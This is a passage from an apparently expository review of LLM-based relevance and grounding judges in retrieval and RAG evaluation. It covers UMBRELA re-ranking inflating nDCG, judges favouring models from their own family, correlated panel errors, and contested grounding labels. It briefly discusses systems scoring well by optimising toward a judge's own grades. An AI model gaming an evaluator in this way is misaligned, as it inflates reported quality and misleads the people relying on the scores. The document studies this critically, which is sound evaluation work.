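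Twelve re-ranked systems got an nDCG above 0.95 from UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 from the assessors' grades. A run sorted by the judge's own grades is already in the best order by those grades, so it loses points only if it failed to retrieve enough of the passages that the judge grades highly. Anyone who read the 0.95 as a measure of quality would think the search problem was almost solved.

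The effect on the order of systems is less certain.

| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top 60, the share of swapped pairs rose from 8% to 18%. Some of that rise may come from the systems becoming more alike, rather than from bias, because they were all given the same last step. Twelve of them ended up within 0.04 of each other under human labels, and any judge, including a second person, would find them harder to order. Having a second assessor score the re-ranked runs would show how much of the fall in tau this similarity explains.

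Among the top 20, agreement was already poor, and re-ranking made it only slightly worse. The tau of −0.40 for the top five comes from only ten pairs of runs, seven of which were in opposite orders. Two unrelated orderings of five runs would have a tau that low or lower about 24% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with UMBRELA ordering the five best runs no better than chance, and it isn't good evidence that UMBRELA reverses their order.

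### Do judges favour LLM-based rankers in general?

Most developers don't try to exploit a judge, but LLM judges might still favour LLM-based systems. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin had versions of Google's Gemini score several rankers on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning queries. All the rankers re-sorted the same 100 passages from BM25. For comparison, they also created "oracle" runs by sorting the passages by TREC's human labels, then made worse versions by swapping good passages with bad ones.

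The table gives some of the nDCG@10 scores for 2019. RankT5 is a ranker built on Google's T5 model.

| Run | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The perfect oracle scored far above every LLM-based ranker with human labels but below all of them with Gemini's. Balog, Metzler and Qin conclude that LLM judges have a clear and substantial bias towards LLM-based rankers.

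But the oracle is ordered by the same human labels that are used to score it, so it has the same advantage as a run that is re-ranked and scored with UMBRELA's labels. It would score lower under any other judge, just as the ranking by Parry and colleagues' annotators scored lower under the original labels. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of a bias specific to LLMs.

BM25 makes a fairer comparison, because it uses neither an LLM nor the human labels. RankT5 leads BM25 by 0.225 under human labels and by 0.204 under Gemini's. For the Gemini-based ranker, the leads are 0.241 and 0.235. So Gemini's labels raised everyone's score but didn't widen the LLM-based rankers' lead. (Scores near 1 have less room to rise, which could hide some favouritism.)

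The same data contain better evidence that a judge favours its own family. Under the human labels for 2020, the Gemini-based ranker scored 0.699 and an otherwise similar ranker using the open model FLAN-UL2 scored 0.718, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. All three of the larger Gemini judges put the Gemini-based ranker first in both years. Its lead over the FLAN-UL2 ranker was largest, at 0.047 and 0.028, when the judge was Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same model the ranker uses. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the lead was 0.019 and 0.016.

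This preference seems to come from which passages the ranker picks, not how they are written. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in a sample of 4,000 query-passage pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the new versions higher overall.

Meng and colleagues also found favouritism between related models. Each of their judges scored BM25 and all eight re-rankers, and tended to rate itself highest. This is almost inevitable, because the judge's labels come from the same scores that produced its ranking. Judges also rated other members of their family highly, which is more informative. Two of the families rated each other second-best and put Rank1, which reasons before it answers, much lower, in some cases near BM25. All three families were trained on the same collection of queries and passages, so the pattern may reflect training data as well as design.

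Meng and colleagues also cite a study by Fröbe, Parry and colleagues (2025), which found that judges built like UMBRELA favour LLM-based search systems. Together, these results make it likely that judges favour closely related models. A general preference for any system that uses an LLM is harder to establish, and its size probably varies with the judge and the system.

### Why a panel of similar models adds less than it seems

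Combining the votes of several judges works well as a remedy for a single judge's errors if the judges make different mistakes. But Fröbe, Parry and colleagues found that large language model relevance assessors agree with one another more than with human assessors.

The scores in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* give an extreme example. On the 2020 queries, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked all 14 runs in the same order, but that order disagreed with the human ranking on 39 of 91 pairs. The choice of runs exaggerates this gap, because 35 of the 39 pairs compared an oracle run with an LLM-based ranker. Still, someone who saw only the two models' rankings would have taken the second as strong confirmation of the first.

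How much a panel is worth depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Suppose n judges are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. Averaging their scores reduces the random error as much as averaging this number of fully independent judges would:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, five judges count as five. If r is 0.5, they count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7, and even a hundred judges count as slightly less than two. If r is 1, the panel is no better than one judge. The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item, so it leaves out any bias that all the judges share.

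Agreement rates alone can't be used to estimate r, because judges agree both when they are all right and when they make the same mistake. Evaluators need human labels on a sample of items to see whether the models go wrong on the same ones, and therefore how much evidence a panel of cheap models provides.

### Using a different model as the judge

If the problem is that the system and the judge share a model, an evaluator could use one model only for judging. Dietz and colleagues recommend this, or a panel that leaves out the vote of any model related to the system under test. Their paper also describes a company, Valence, that uses separate models to write and score its workplace coaching dialogues because its LLM judge had been rating them higher than people did.

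An evaluator can avoid using GPT-4o to judge a GPT-4o system without giving up much accuracy. According to *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025), UMBRELA performs about as well with DeepSeek V3 as with GPT-4o, and slightly worse with Llama 3.3 70B.

Two equally accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. Dietz and colleagues warn that bias may persist because models learn from overlapping data, and the preferences Meng and colleagues found between model families also suggest this. The smaller lead that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the Flash-based ranker is consistent with using a different model as a precaution. The evidence as a whole supports that precaution, but it doesn't show that a different model is an independent judge.

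Evaluators sometimes use the judge's model in every system being scored. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 writes the answers for every version of a RAG system and also judges them. The paper argues that a preference for GPT-5.1's own text can't favour one version over another, because GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers. It also reports checking a subsample of 50 queries with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

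This removes the most obvious advantage, but it assumes the preference is equally strong for every version. Suppose one version has GPT-5.1 revise its draft until GPT-5.1 accepts it, and another stays close to the sources' wording. The first may score higher with the judge without being any better for readers. Every system in Clarke and Dietz's simulation also had the same access to the judge, and agreement with people still fell. Checking with a second model is therefore worthwhile, though a sample of human verdicts would be stronger evidence.

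### Giving the judge something the systems lack

Faggioli and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a judge might be too expensive to use as a search system, so the judge and the systems it scores would be different models. But they noted that a system can apply an expensive model to just a few documents. In the TREC 2024 retrieval task, re-ranking a run required grading only 100 passages per query.

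Their other suggestion was that the judge might know more than the systems do. Soboroff makes an exception here too. A judge trained on human labels for the test queries can measure systems that contain the untrained version of the same model, as long as those systems have no access to the labels. In 2007, Büttcher and colleagues similarly trained a classifier on TREC's existing judgments and used it to label documents that assessors hadn't seen. The judge loses its advantage once a system gets the same labels, or once a better model can do as well without them.

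Giving the judge extra information helps only if the systems can't guess it. For example, an organiser might give the judge a private list of points that a good passage should cover. If a language model can predict most of that list from the query, a system can search for those points without seeing the list. Dietz and colleagues propose testing this in advance by asking a model to guess the secret information, then using the guess in place of the real information and checking whether the ranking of systems changes. If the ranking barely changes, keeping the information secret offers little protection.

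## What counts as grounded, and do people agree on it?

To judge whether a source supports a statement, people need a rule for how far the statement may go beyond the source's wording. The common rules lead to different verdicts on the same sentence, so people can disagree about support even though, unlike with relevance, they don't have to guess what a searcher wanted.

### Three rules, four sentences

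Suppose a source consists of one sentence: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, and Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface about six and a half hours later." The table shows how three rules treat four sentences from an answer. Strict entailment accepts a sentence only if it must be true whenever the source is true. A looser rule also accepts what a sensible reader would infer from it. Factual correctness accepts any true sentence, regardless of the source.

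| Answer sentence | Strict entailment | Common-sense inference allowed | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong set foot on the Moon some six and a half hours after Apollo 11 landed. (paraphrase) | Supported | Supported | Correct |
| Armstrong travelled to the Moon on Apollo 11. (inference) | Not supported | Supported | Correct |
| Michael Collins stayed in orbit around the Moon. (true, but not in the source) | Not supported | Not supported | Correct |
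| Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1968. (contradiction) | Not supported | Not supported | Incorrect |

The source doesn't state how Armstrong got to the Moon, though almost any reader would assume he came on Apollo 11. The share of faulty sentences is 75% under strict entailment, 50% if inference is allowed and 25% if the standard is factual correctness.

A sentence can also be true and still contradict its source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. An answer that calls water odorless is then ungrounded but factually correct.

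### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposed a widely used rule called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement passes if a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that it holds "according to the source."

Assessors first read the answer without the source and decide whether its meaning is clear. Hiding the source at this stage stops them from using it to interpret a vague answer. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, and assessors check that fuller statement. They then see the source and decide whether it fully supports everything in the answer. An answer fails if it has misleading wording, leaves out needed context or changes a detail even slightly.

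Even a strict assessor has to make some inferences. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer says the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The definition doesn't settle whether the generic hearer knows this. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real assessors will differ in such cases because of their culture and expertise.

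Their assessors agreed fairly well. Nine full-time staff trained on pilot tasks, explaining each verdict in writing, and the researchers added recurring hard cases to the guidelines. Five people then judged each item. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two assessors, was between 0.69 and 0.79 on four datasets. Any two assessors gave the same verdict 88% to 92% of the time.

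The staff agreed less with two of the paper's own authors than with each other. These two experts judged 50 news summaries and 50 conversational answers, and settled their differences by discussion. Alpha between the staff and the experts was 0.61 for the summaries and 0.54 for the answers. The experts were usually stricter. For example, they rejected an answer about a charity that John Mayer created because the passage calls the founder only "mayer". The staff had a good case for accepting it, since the next sentence of the passage mentions "john mayer items".

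With less preparation, agreement can be much lower. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), three crowd workers each judged 101 sentences and their sources after a 20-minute qualification round. Fleiss' kappa, another version of kappa for several assessors, was 0.37. Parry and colleagues found 0.28 to 0.31 for relevance, but the tasks and the mix of items differ too much to compare the two results.

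People don't naturally write to the AIS standard either. Excluding unclear summaries, Rashkin and colleagues' assessors found full support for only 54% of the highlights that journalists had written for their own news articles, compared with 87% to 99% of summaries by three models. The model that copied its sentences from the article did best, so a model can score well on grounding by copying.

### Additions that readers may welcome

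FaithBench divides unsupported content by whether readers would mind it. Its assessors marked parts of model-written summaries with one of three labels:

- Benign content isn't in the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome.
- Questionable content is a hallucination to some people and not to others.
- Unwanted content either contradicts the source or is neither supported by it nor true.

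Each summary gets the worst label given to any part of it. The sentence about Collins would probably count as benign, so this scheme brings factual correctness back into a test of grounding. The share of summaries with a hallucination depends heavily on which labels are counted. The table gives this share for four of the ten models.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
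|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 75% | 84% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet does far better than Qwen2.5-7B if only unwanted content counts, but the two tie if everything counts, because many of Claude's summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo swap places between the two counts, but the percentages imply about 61 summaries per model, so the swap depends on only two or three summaries.

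Most of the 11 assessors were experts in hallucination detection, yet when they worked independently in a first round, they sometimes agreed no better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements and could keep their labels if they were confident. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.75 when consistent summaries were compared with unwanted ones, 0.68 when benign summaries were added to the consistent group, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third group. These figures seem to come from after the discussion, in which case they overstate how well people agree on their own. But the researchers chose summaries that automatic detectors had disagreed about, and on which those detectors did little better than guessing, so people would probably agree more on ordinary summaries.

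### Claims that depend on outside knowledge

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that FaithBench's categories are too subjective and that AIS doesn't specify what the generic hearer knows. Their benchmark, VeriGray, adds an Out-Dependent label for sentences that follow from the source only when it is combined with outside knowledge. In one example, an article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament. A reader would find support for that claim only if they knew that the jacket stands for a Masters win.

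Assessors had to cite a web page for each sentence they marked as Out-Dependent. Of the 2,044 sentences, about 9% got this label, another 15% contradicted the source or had no support anywhere, and less than 1% had ambiguous wording. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful by VeriGray's definitions, and a further 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Its error rate could be reported as 6% or 22%, depending on whether that second group counts as errors.

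The new category is useful, but it combines two kinds of sentence. A golf fan can work out from the article that Nicklaus won the Masters, but no reader can learn anything about Collins from the Apollo source. Both sentences are still Out-Dependent, because any true statement follows from the source plus outside knowledge if that knowledge includes the statement itself.

The boundaries also still require judgment. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of how people normally use language as part of every source. Someone who thinks ordinary usage implies that Armstrong flew on Apollo 11 would call that sentence supported, while someone who thinks this requires knowledge of history would call it Out-Dependent.

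One of Ding and colleagues' corrections to FaithBench is open to dispute. A news article reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which a summary changes to Syrian airspace. All of FaithBench's assessors labeled this change unwanted. Ding and colleagues relabeled it as ambiguous because the summary's accuracy depends on what "its" refers to. But Turkey is the only country named in the sentence, so the original label looks at least as good.

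Two graduate students labeled VeriGray and reviewed each other's work, with five language models flagging possible mistakes. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed before the review. VeriGray's definitions are more precise than FaithBench's, but they haven't been shown to make people agree more.

### When the target is truth

Some benchmarks measure grounding when they are meant to measure factual correctness. To test a hallucination detector, researchers often have a model answer trivia questions, then label each answer automatically by comparing it with a short reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model adds a true detail about the city, a labeler that requires support in the reference will mark the detail as a hallucination.

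Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. Three small open models each answered 300 questions, and a person labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using the reference first and the web if necessary. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail, as in "Paris, founded in 1887", but "I am not sure" did not count. A second person independently labeled 300 of the answers, and kappa between the two was 0.81 overall and 0.69 on questions designed to invite common misconceptions. The overall figure is higher than most of those for grounding, perhaps because many trivia answers are easy to look up.

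Seven LLM judges then labeled the same answers. A grounding-style prompt defined a hallucination as anything the reference didn't support and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. A factual-correctness prompt allowed correct details missing from the reference. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of one model's 147 correct answers as hallucinations under the grounding-style prompt and 40 under the factual-correctness prompt.

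The prompts also differed in length and layout, so Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each rule and tested all four with GPT-5-mini. The rule affected agreement with the human labels more than the format did. Kappa was 0.41 and 0.31 for the grounding versions, and 0.71 and 0.74 for the factual ones.

Another experiment removed the elaborations from answers and reran the grounding-style prompt. The share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted, and four went the other way. True elaborations therefore caused more than half of the false alarms.

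These are false alarms only because the target was factual correctness. The judges had instructions to reject anything the reference didn't support, and GPT-5.4 mostly did. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human labels much better under the same prompt, flagging only 28 of the same 147 correct answers, probably because it didn't apply the instructions literally. That would be a fault in a judge of grounding. Valjakka and colleagues have no human labels for grounding, so they can't show which judge followed the instructions better.

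The experiment also used references only a few words long, which makes almost any full answer look unsupported. A retrieval-augmented system has whole passages to draw on, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that grounding is often the right target for such systems.

### One label for a whole summary

Even when a benchmark states its rule, its assessors may not have followed it. Most summarization benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but they collect one human label for the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that people accept a summary when most of it is right.

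Five open models labeled each sentence in a summary 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported, and the summary's score was either the minimum or the average of those labels. If one sentence out of three is unsupported, the average is 0.67, but the minimum is 0, which follows the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unsupported. On two of four benchmarks, the average correlated better than the minimum with the summary's label for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three of the five.

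Mistakes by the models could also explain this pattern, because a single false alarm takes the minimum to 0 but moves the average only a little. Zhang and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and concluded that the models were accurate enough to rule this out. A more serious problem is that the clearest statistical evidence comes from the HaluEval benchmark. Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT, not people, as its annotator, so its labels can't show much about human habits.

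The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that the benchmarks labeled faithful but in which all five models flagged the same sentence or sentences. Outside HaluEval, a reviewer confirmed that 37 of the 51 flagged sentences were unsupported. So some summaries labeled faithful contain unsupported sentences, and a judge that catches them is marked wrong.

### Re-checking the labels

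Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each item has a statement, a document, and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every item. If a model disagreed with the label and the model's reasoning passed a check by three LLM judges, two of the researchers examined the item.

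They examined 344 items in this way and found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 mistakes by the models. At first the two people agreed on only 52.4% of the items, and they had to go through many of the rest again. The most common ambiguity was missing context, as when a document doesn't give a person's full name but the statement does. That was also the issue in the John Mayer example. Other ambiguities involved vague wording, background knowledge (such as whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same team) and rounded numbers.

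About 16% of the 1,749 items were wrong or ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they had already used a language model to remove many unclear statements and balanced the two labels.

Cleaning the data changed the ranking of the verifiers, the models that check statements against documents. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth out of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. On the ambiguous items alone, o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 on an accuracy measure called macro F1, compared with 13.5 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 30.9 for MiniCheck.

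Seo and colleagues find this order unintuitive and suggest that different benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. How the items were selected probably explains more of it, because an item reached the ambiguous set only if a strong language model had disagreed with its label. Other strong models are likely to disagree with the same labels, so they were almost bound to score badly on that set.

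*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed summaries on which the existing label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't all agree. Two authors independently judged all 41 such summaries from one dataset and the first 100 of 242 from another, and they agreed with each other on 88% and 83% of them, respectively. When both models disagreed with the label, the final decision matched the models 71% of the time in the first dataset and 87% in the second. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on the first dataset rose from 88% to 96%.

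The procedure favored the models. The adjudicators saw each model's verdict with its reasoning and the exact words it flagged, while the original label came with no explanation. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the case, and the two models had two of the five votes. The adjudicators also used their own definitions of hallucination and chose that label in 73% to 83% of the conflicts. Some of the labels they corrected as errors may have come from consistently applying a more lenient rule.

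The two studies changed labels in opposite directions. After Seo and colleagues' review, unsupported items dropped from about 870 to 693, while supported items rose slightly even though ambiguous items had been removed. Atasoy and colleagues ended up with more hallucinations. If both reviews had only corrected mistakes, the difference would have to come from the datasets, but it could also come from the standards of the reviewers and of the models that picked the cases.

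### Why reviewing only the conflicts helps the judge

Both studies reviewed only items on which a model's judgment differed from the label. With yes-or-no labels, every correction changes one of that model's errors into a correct answer. The review can raise the model's score but can't lower it, because it leaves out items on which the model and the label are both wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a judge is also wrong on 100 items, and both are wrong on 50 of the same items. The judge then disagrees with the label on 100 items, and the label is wrong on 50 of those. The judge's measured accuracy is 90%, the same as its true accuracy. If reviewers then check those 100 disagreements without error, they correct 50 labels. The judge's measured accuracy rises to 95%, five points above its true accuracy.

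The problem grows with the number of mistakes the judge and the assessors share. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on only about 10 items, and the same review would give 91%, close to the truth. Shared mistakes seem likely when an error is hard to notice, such as a slightly altered date in a long document.

Seo and colleagues excluded from their ranking the four models that picked the items. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because other language models tend to make similar mistakes. They also report finding few bad labels among the unreviewed items in preliminary experiments. In a stronger design, reviewers would re-check a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed, without knowing which verdicts came from people and which from models.

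### What accuracy means when labels are contested

Wrong and ambiguous labels limit how high an accurate judge can score. Suppose the counts from Seo and colleagues are right and no other labels are wrong. A judge that is right on every clear item would match 1,473 labels, plus perhaps half of the 159 ambiguous ones by chance, for an accuracy of 89%. To score 95% on the same labels, a judge would have to reproduce some of the assessors' mistakes or guess their verdicts on ambiguous items unusually well.

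Contested items can also decide which judge looks better. Suppose a benchmark has 910 clear items and 90 on which careful people disagree.

| | Clear items right | Contested labels matched | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 860 of 910 | 40 of 90 | 90% |
| Judge B | 850 of 910 | 60 of 90 | 91% |

Judge A makes fewer definite mistakes, but judge B ranks first because its standard for what counts as grounded matches that of these particular assessors. This match is useful if the assessors applied the rule the user cares about, such as a company's policy on what its chatbot may add to a source, but it is of little use if the labels come from several benchmarks with different rules.

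Reporting the two groups separately would be more informative. Judge A is right on 94.5% of the clear items. Its overall accuracy is 86% if all the contested items count against it and 95% if they all count in its favor, so a difference of two or three points between judges could easily come from the choice of rule. For the contested items, it is more useful to report how often the judge flags them, since that shows whether it leans towards a strict or a lenient rule. A medical publisher may want every claim that depends on outside knowledge flagged, while a sports site may accept a golfer in a green jacket being described as a Masters winner.

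## How accurate are automated judges of grounding?

Published accuracies for grounding judges range from about 50%, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no label, to 95%. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests. The judges usually rank systems in roughly the same order as people do, but their estimates of how much of the text is unsupported can be far off from people's. Some of the disagreement comes from contested labels, and some from how the judges work.

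### Four designs

Early judges were mostly entailment classifiers, small models trained to decide whether one text implies another. The classifier reads the source and a sentence from the output and returns a score between 0 and 1. The sentence counts as grounded if its score is above a threshold, often 0.5. Many of these models can read only a few hundred words at a time, so the software cuts a long source into chunks, scores the sentence against each chunk and keeps the highest score.

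Chunking fails when the evidence for a claim is spread across the source. Suppose a long article gives the time of the Moon landing near the beginning and the time of Armstrong's first step near the end. The article supports a claim about the time between the two events, but no single chunk does. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran the same checker with and without splitting sources into chunks of 500 tokens (word pieces). Where chunking separated words that a claim had drawn from different parts of the source, it changed more than 10% of verdicts to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% changed in the opposite direction.

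In a second design, a language model splits the answer into short statements, a checker compares each one with the source, and a program combines the verdicts. This shows an editor which part of an answer is at fault, but each step can go wrong. When splitting the answer, the model can drop a qualification, leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to, or turn "A happened because of B" into two true statements that omit the causal link.

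Errors also build up when the verdicts are combined. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing. Missed errors can build up too. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated systems' rates of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, and the share of summaries containing at least one such claim by up to 29.8 points.

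Splitting doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared many judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. Averaged over four datasets, splitting raised the score of a small version of the MiniCheck classifier from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of a version with 7 billion parameters from 73.5% to 71.2%.

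The third design is to prompt a large language model with the source, the sentence or answer, and a definition of support. The model can process long sources and needs no task-specific training, but it may apply the definition loosely. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and judged the whole sentence supported, confused related terms such as "police" and "security specialists", or rated a sentence as partially supported when it only shared a theme with the passage.

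### Showing the judge earlier mistakes

Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge gives a language model judge human-labelled examples of other answers based on the same source. The examples come from FaithBench, which has ten annotated summaries of each article. To judge one summary, the model receives the article, the other nine summaries and the annotators' notes on them. The notes show which details of the article other systems got wrong and how strict the annotators were.

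OpenAI's o3-mini, when given examples, achieved a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without them. Its sensitivity was 81% (322/396) and its specificity was 87% (176/203).

Those counts leave out the 151 of 750 summaries that annotators had labeled benign or questionable. FaithJudge flagged 40% of the benign summaries and 57% of the questionable ones. If benign summaries count as acceptable and questionable ones as faulty, sensitivity is 360/463 and specificity is 226/287, so balanced accuracy falls to 78%, which is still a large improvement.

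FaithJudge also ordered the ten models much more like the annotators did. It reversed 6 of the 45 pairs, against 16 for the existing leaderboard of the company Vectara, which relies on a small classifier. (Most of FaithJudge's developers worked at Vectara, so they were criticising their own product.)

The main limit of this design is that people must first annotate several answers to the same source. That is practical for a leaderboard that tests every new model on the same articles, but not for a chatbot that retrieves different pages for every question. The judge may also reproduce the annotators' mistakes, and Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench.

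### GPT-4o against NIST's assessors

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o, prompted directly, with NIST's human assessors on 45 submissions to TREC's 2024 RAG track. Both labeled the same pairs of an answer sentence and the first passage it cited. For 22 queries (6,742 pairs), the assessors labeled the pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels. For another 14 queries (4,165 pairs), they saw GPT-4o's label for each pair and could change it.

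| | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors, from scratch | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Assessors who saw GPT-4o's label | 44% | 26% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 49% | 32% | 19% |

When the assessors worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o, out of three options, for 56% of pairs. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement at the rates in the table, so kappa is about 0.33.

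The assessors judged 2,338 pairs (35%) unsupported, while GPT-4o judged only 1,211 (18%) unsupported. Someone who relied on GPT-4o would therefore have reported about half the assessors' rate of unsupported citations. Of the pairs the assessors called unsupported, GPT-4o agreed on 39%, but rated 44% as partly supported and 17% as fully supported. If the assessors were right, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 39% to unsupported sentences and a specificity of 93%.

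The submissions still ranked in much the same order under GPT-4o's labels as under the assessors'. Kendall's tau was above 0.79 for both weighted precision and weighted recall, so at most about one pair of submissions in ten was in the wrong order. Over all the pairs labeled from scratch, the average support score was 0.64 under GPT-4o's labels and 0.53 under the assessors'. As with relevance grades, leniency that raises every score by a similar amount leaves the order unchanged.

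Exact agreement rose to 72% when assessors saw GPT-4o's label. The queries were different, so easier material could explain some of the rise, but GPT-4o used "no support" about equally often on both sets. More likely, seeing the label influenced the assessors, especially in borderline cases. They still overruled it when they thought it was badly wrong. In 6.3% of pairs, GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose no support, compared with 5.9% when assessors worked without seeing its label. Higher agreement doesn't show that the labels improved, because seeing a suggested label can help an assessor notice a missed detail but can also lead a tired assessor to accept a mistake.

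### A re-check of the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and NIST's assessors, up to 15 per query, and had another person label them from scratch. Where the assessors had also labeled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time (kappa 0.29) and with the assessors 31% of the time (kappa −0.03). Where the assessors had seen GPT-4o's label, kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the assessors. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people.

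The kappa of −0.03 probably understates how well two people agree on support, because the sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagree. Whenever a third person matches GPT-4o on one of these pairs, that person automatically disagrees with the assessor. Most people would probably agree with both GPT-4o and the assessor on the pairs the sample leaves out.

Suppose the third person would confirm 90% of the labels that GPT-4o and the assessors shared. Over all the pairs labeled from scratch, agreement would then be

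with the assessors: 0.56 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.31 ≈ 64%

with GPT-4o: 0.56 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.51 ≈ 73%

The two people would agree with each other more often than GPT-4o and the assessors did, even though their kappa on the disagreements is about zero. The 90% figure is an assumption, because the new judge saw none of the shared labels. Re-labeling a random sample of all the pairs would have provided a measured figure instead.

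The new judge's preference for GPT-4o's labels may also reflect a lenient standard. In the sample, the assessors had marked 47% of the pairs as unsupported, GPT-4o had marked about half as partially supported, and the new judge marked 50% as fully supported. Since GPT-4o's label was usually more generous than the assessors', a lenient judge would tend to side with it even if the assessors had applied the written rule correctly. A judge as strict as the assessors might have sided with them instead.

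Some of the assessors' labels were plainly wrong. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both their ages as 19, but the assessor marked the sentence as unsupported. Other cases are less clear. GPT-4o judged a sentence about "some partners" to be partially supported. Thakur and colleagues count this as a mistake, although the passage they quote names only one partner. To find out how often the assessors and GPT-4o were each wrong, several people would have to label such pairs of sentences and passages independently and point to the words they relied on.

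Llama 3.1 405B labeled the same 537 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, with a kappa of 0.60 on the pairs labeled from scratch. This agreement is only limited evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy, because both models chose partial support for about half of the sample and may share a tendency toward that label.

### Uneven leniency at TREC 2025

The next year's judge, GPT-OSS 120B, also gave higher support scores than the assessors did. Upadhyay and colleagues report scores from both for 17 queries. The same run ranked first with both, with a weighted recall of 0.84 from the assessors and 0.95 from the model.

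But the extra credit varied greatly from run to run. One run gained only 0.04, while another went from 0.48 to 0.79 and rose from 17th place to sixth. Among the 20 runs that the assessors scored highest, the model reversed the order of 27 of 190 pairs, for a tau of about 0.72. Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable surrogate for ranking runs, but as with relevance, it is more reliable for telling strong runs from weak ones than for choosing between two good ones.

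The track also measures completeness with nuggets, which are short facts that a good answer should contain. Deciding whether an answer contains a nugget is similar to judging support, except that the answer is the source. An answer's score is the share of vital nuggets it fully supports.

Human assessors edited a list of nuggets and then matched the nuggets to the answers from 20 runs. When GPT-4.1 did the matching with the same list, every run's score rose, and the average went from 0.25 to 0.34. The ranking stayed similar, although the top two runs swapped places. When models also wrote the nuggets, without human editing, the average rose to 0.39.

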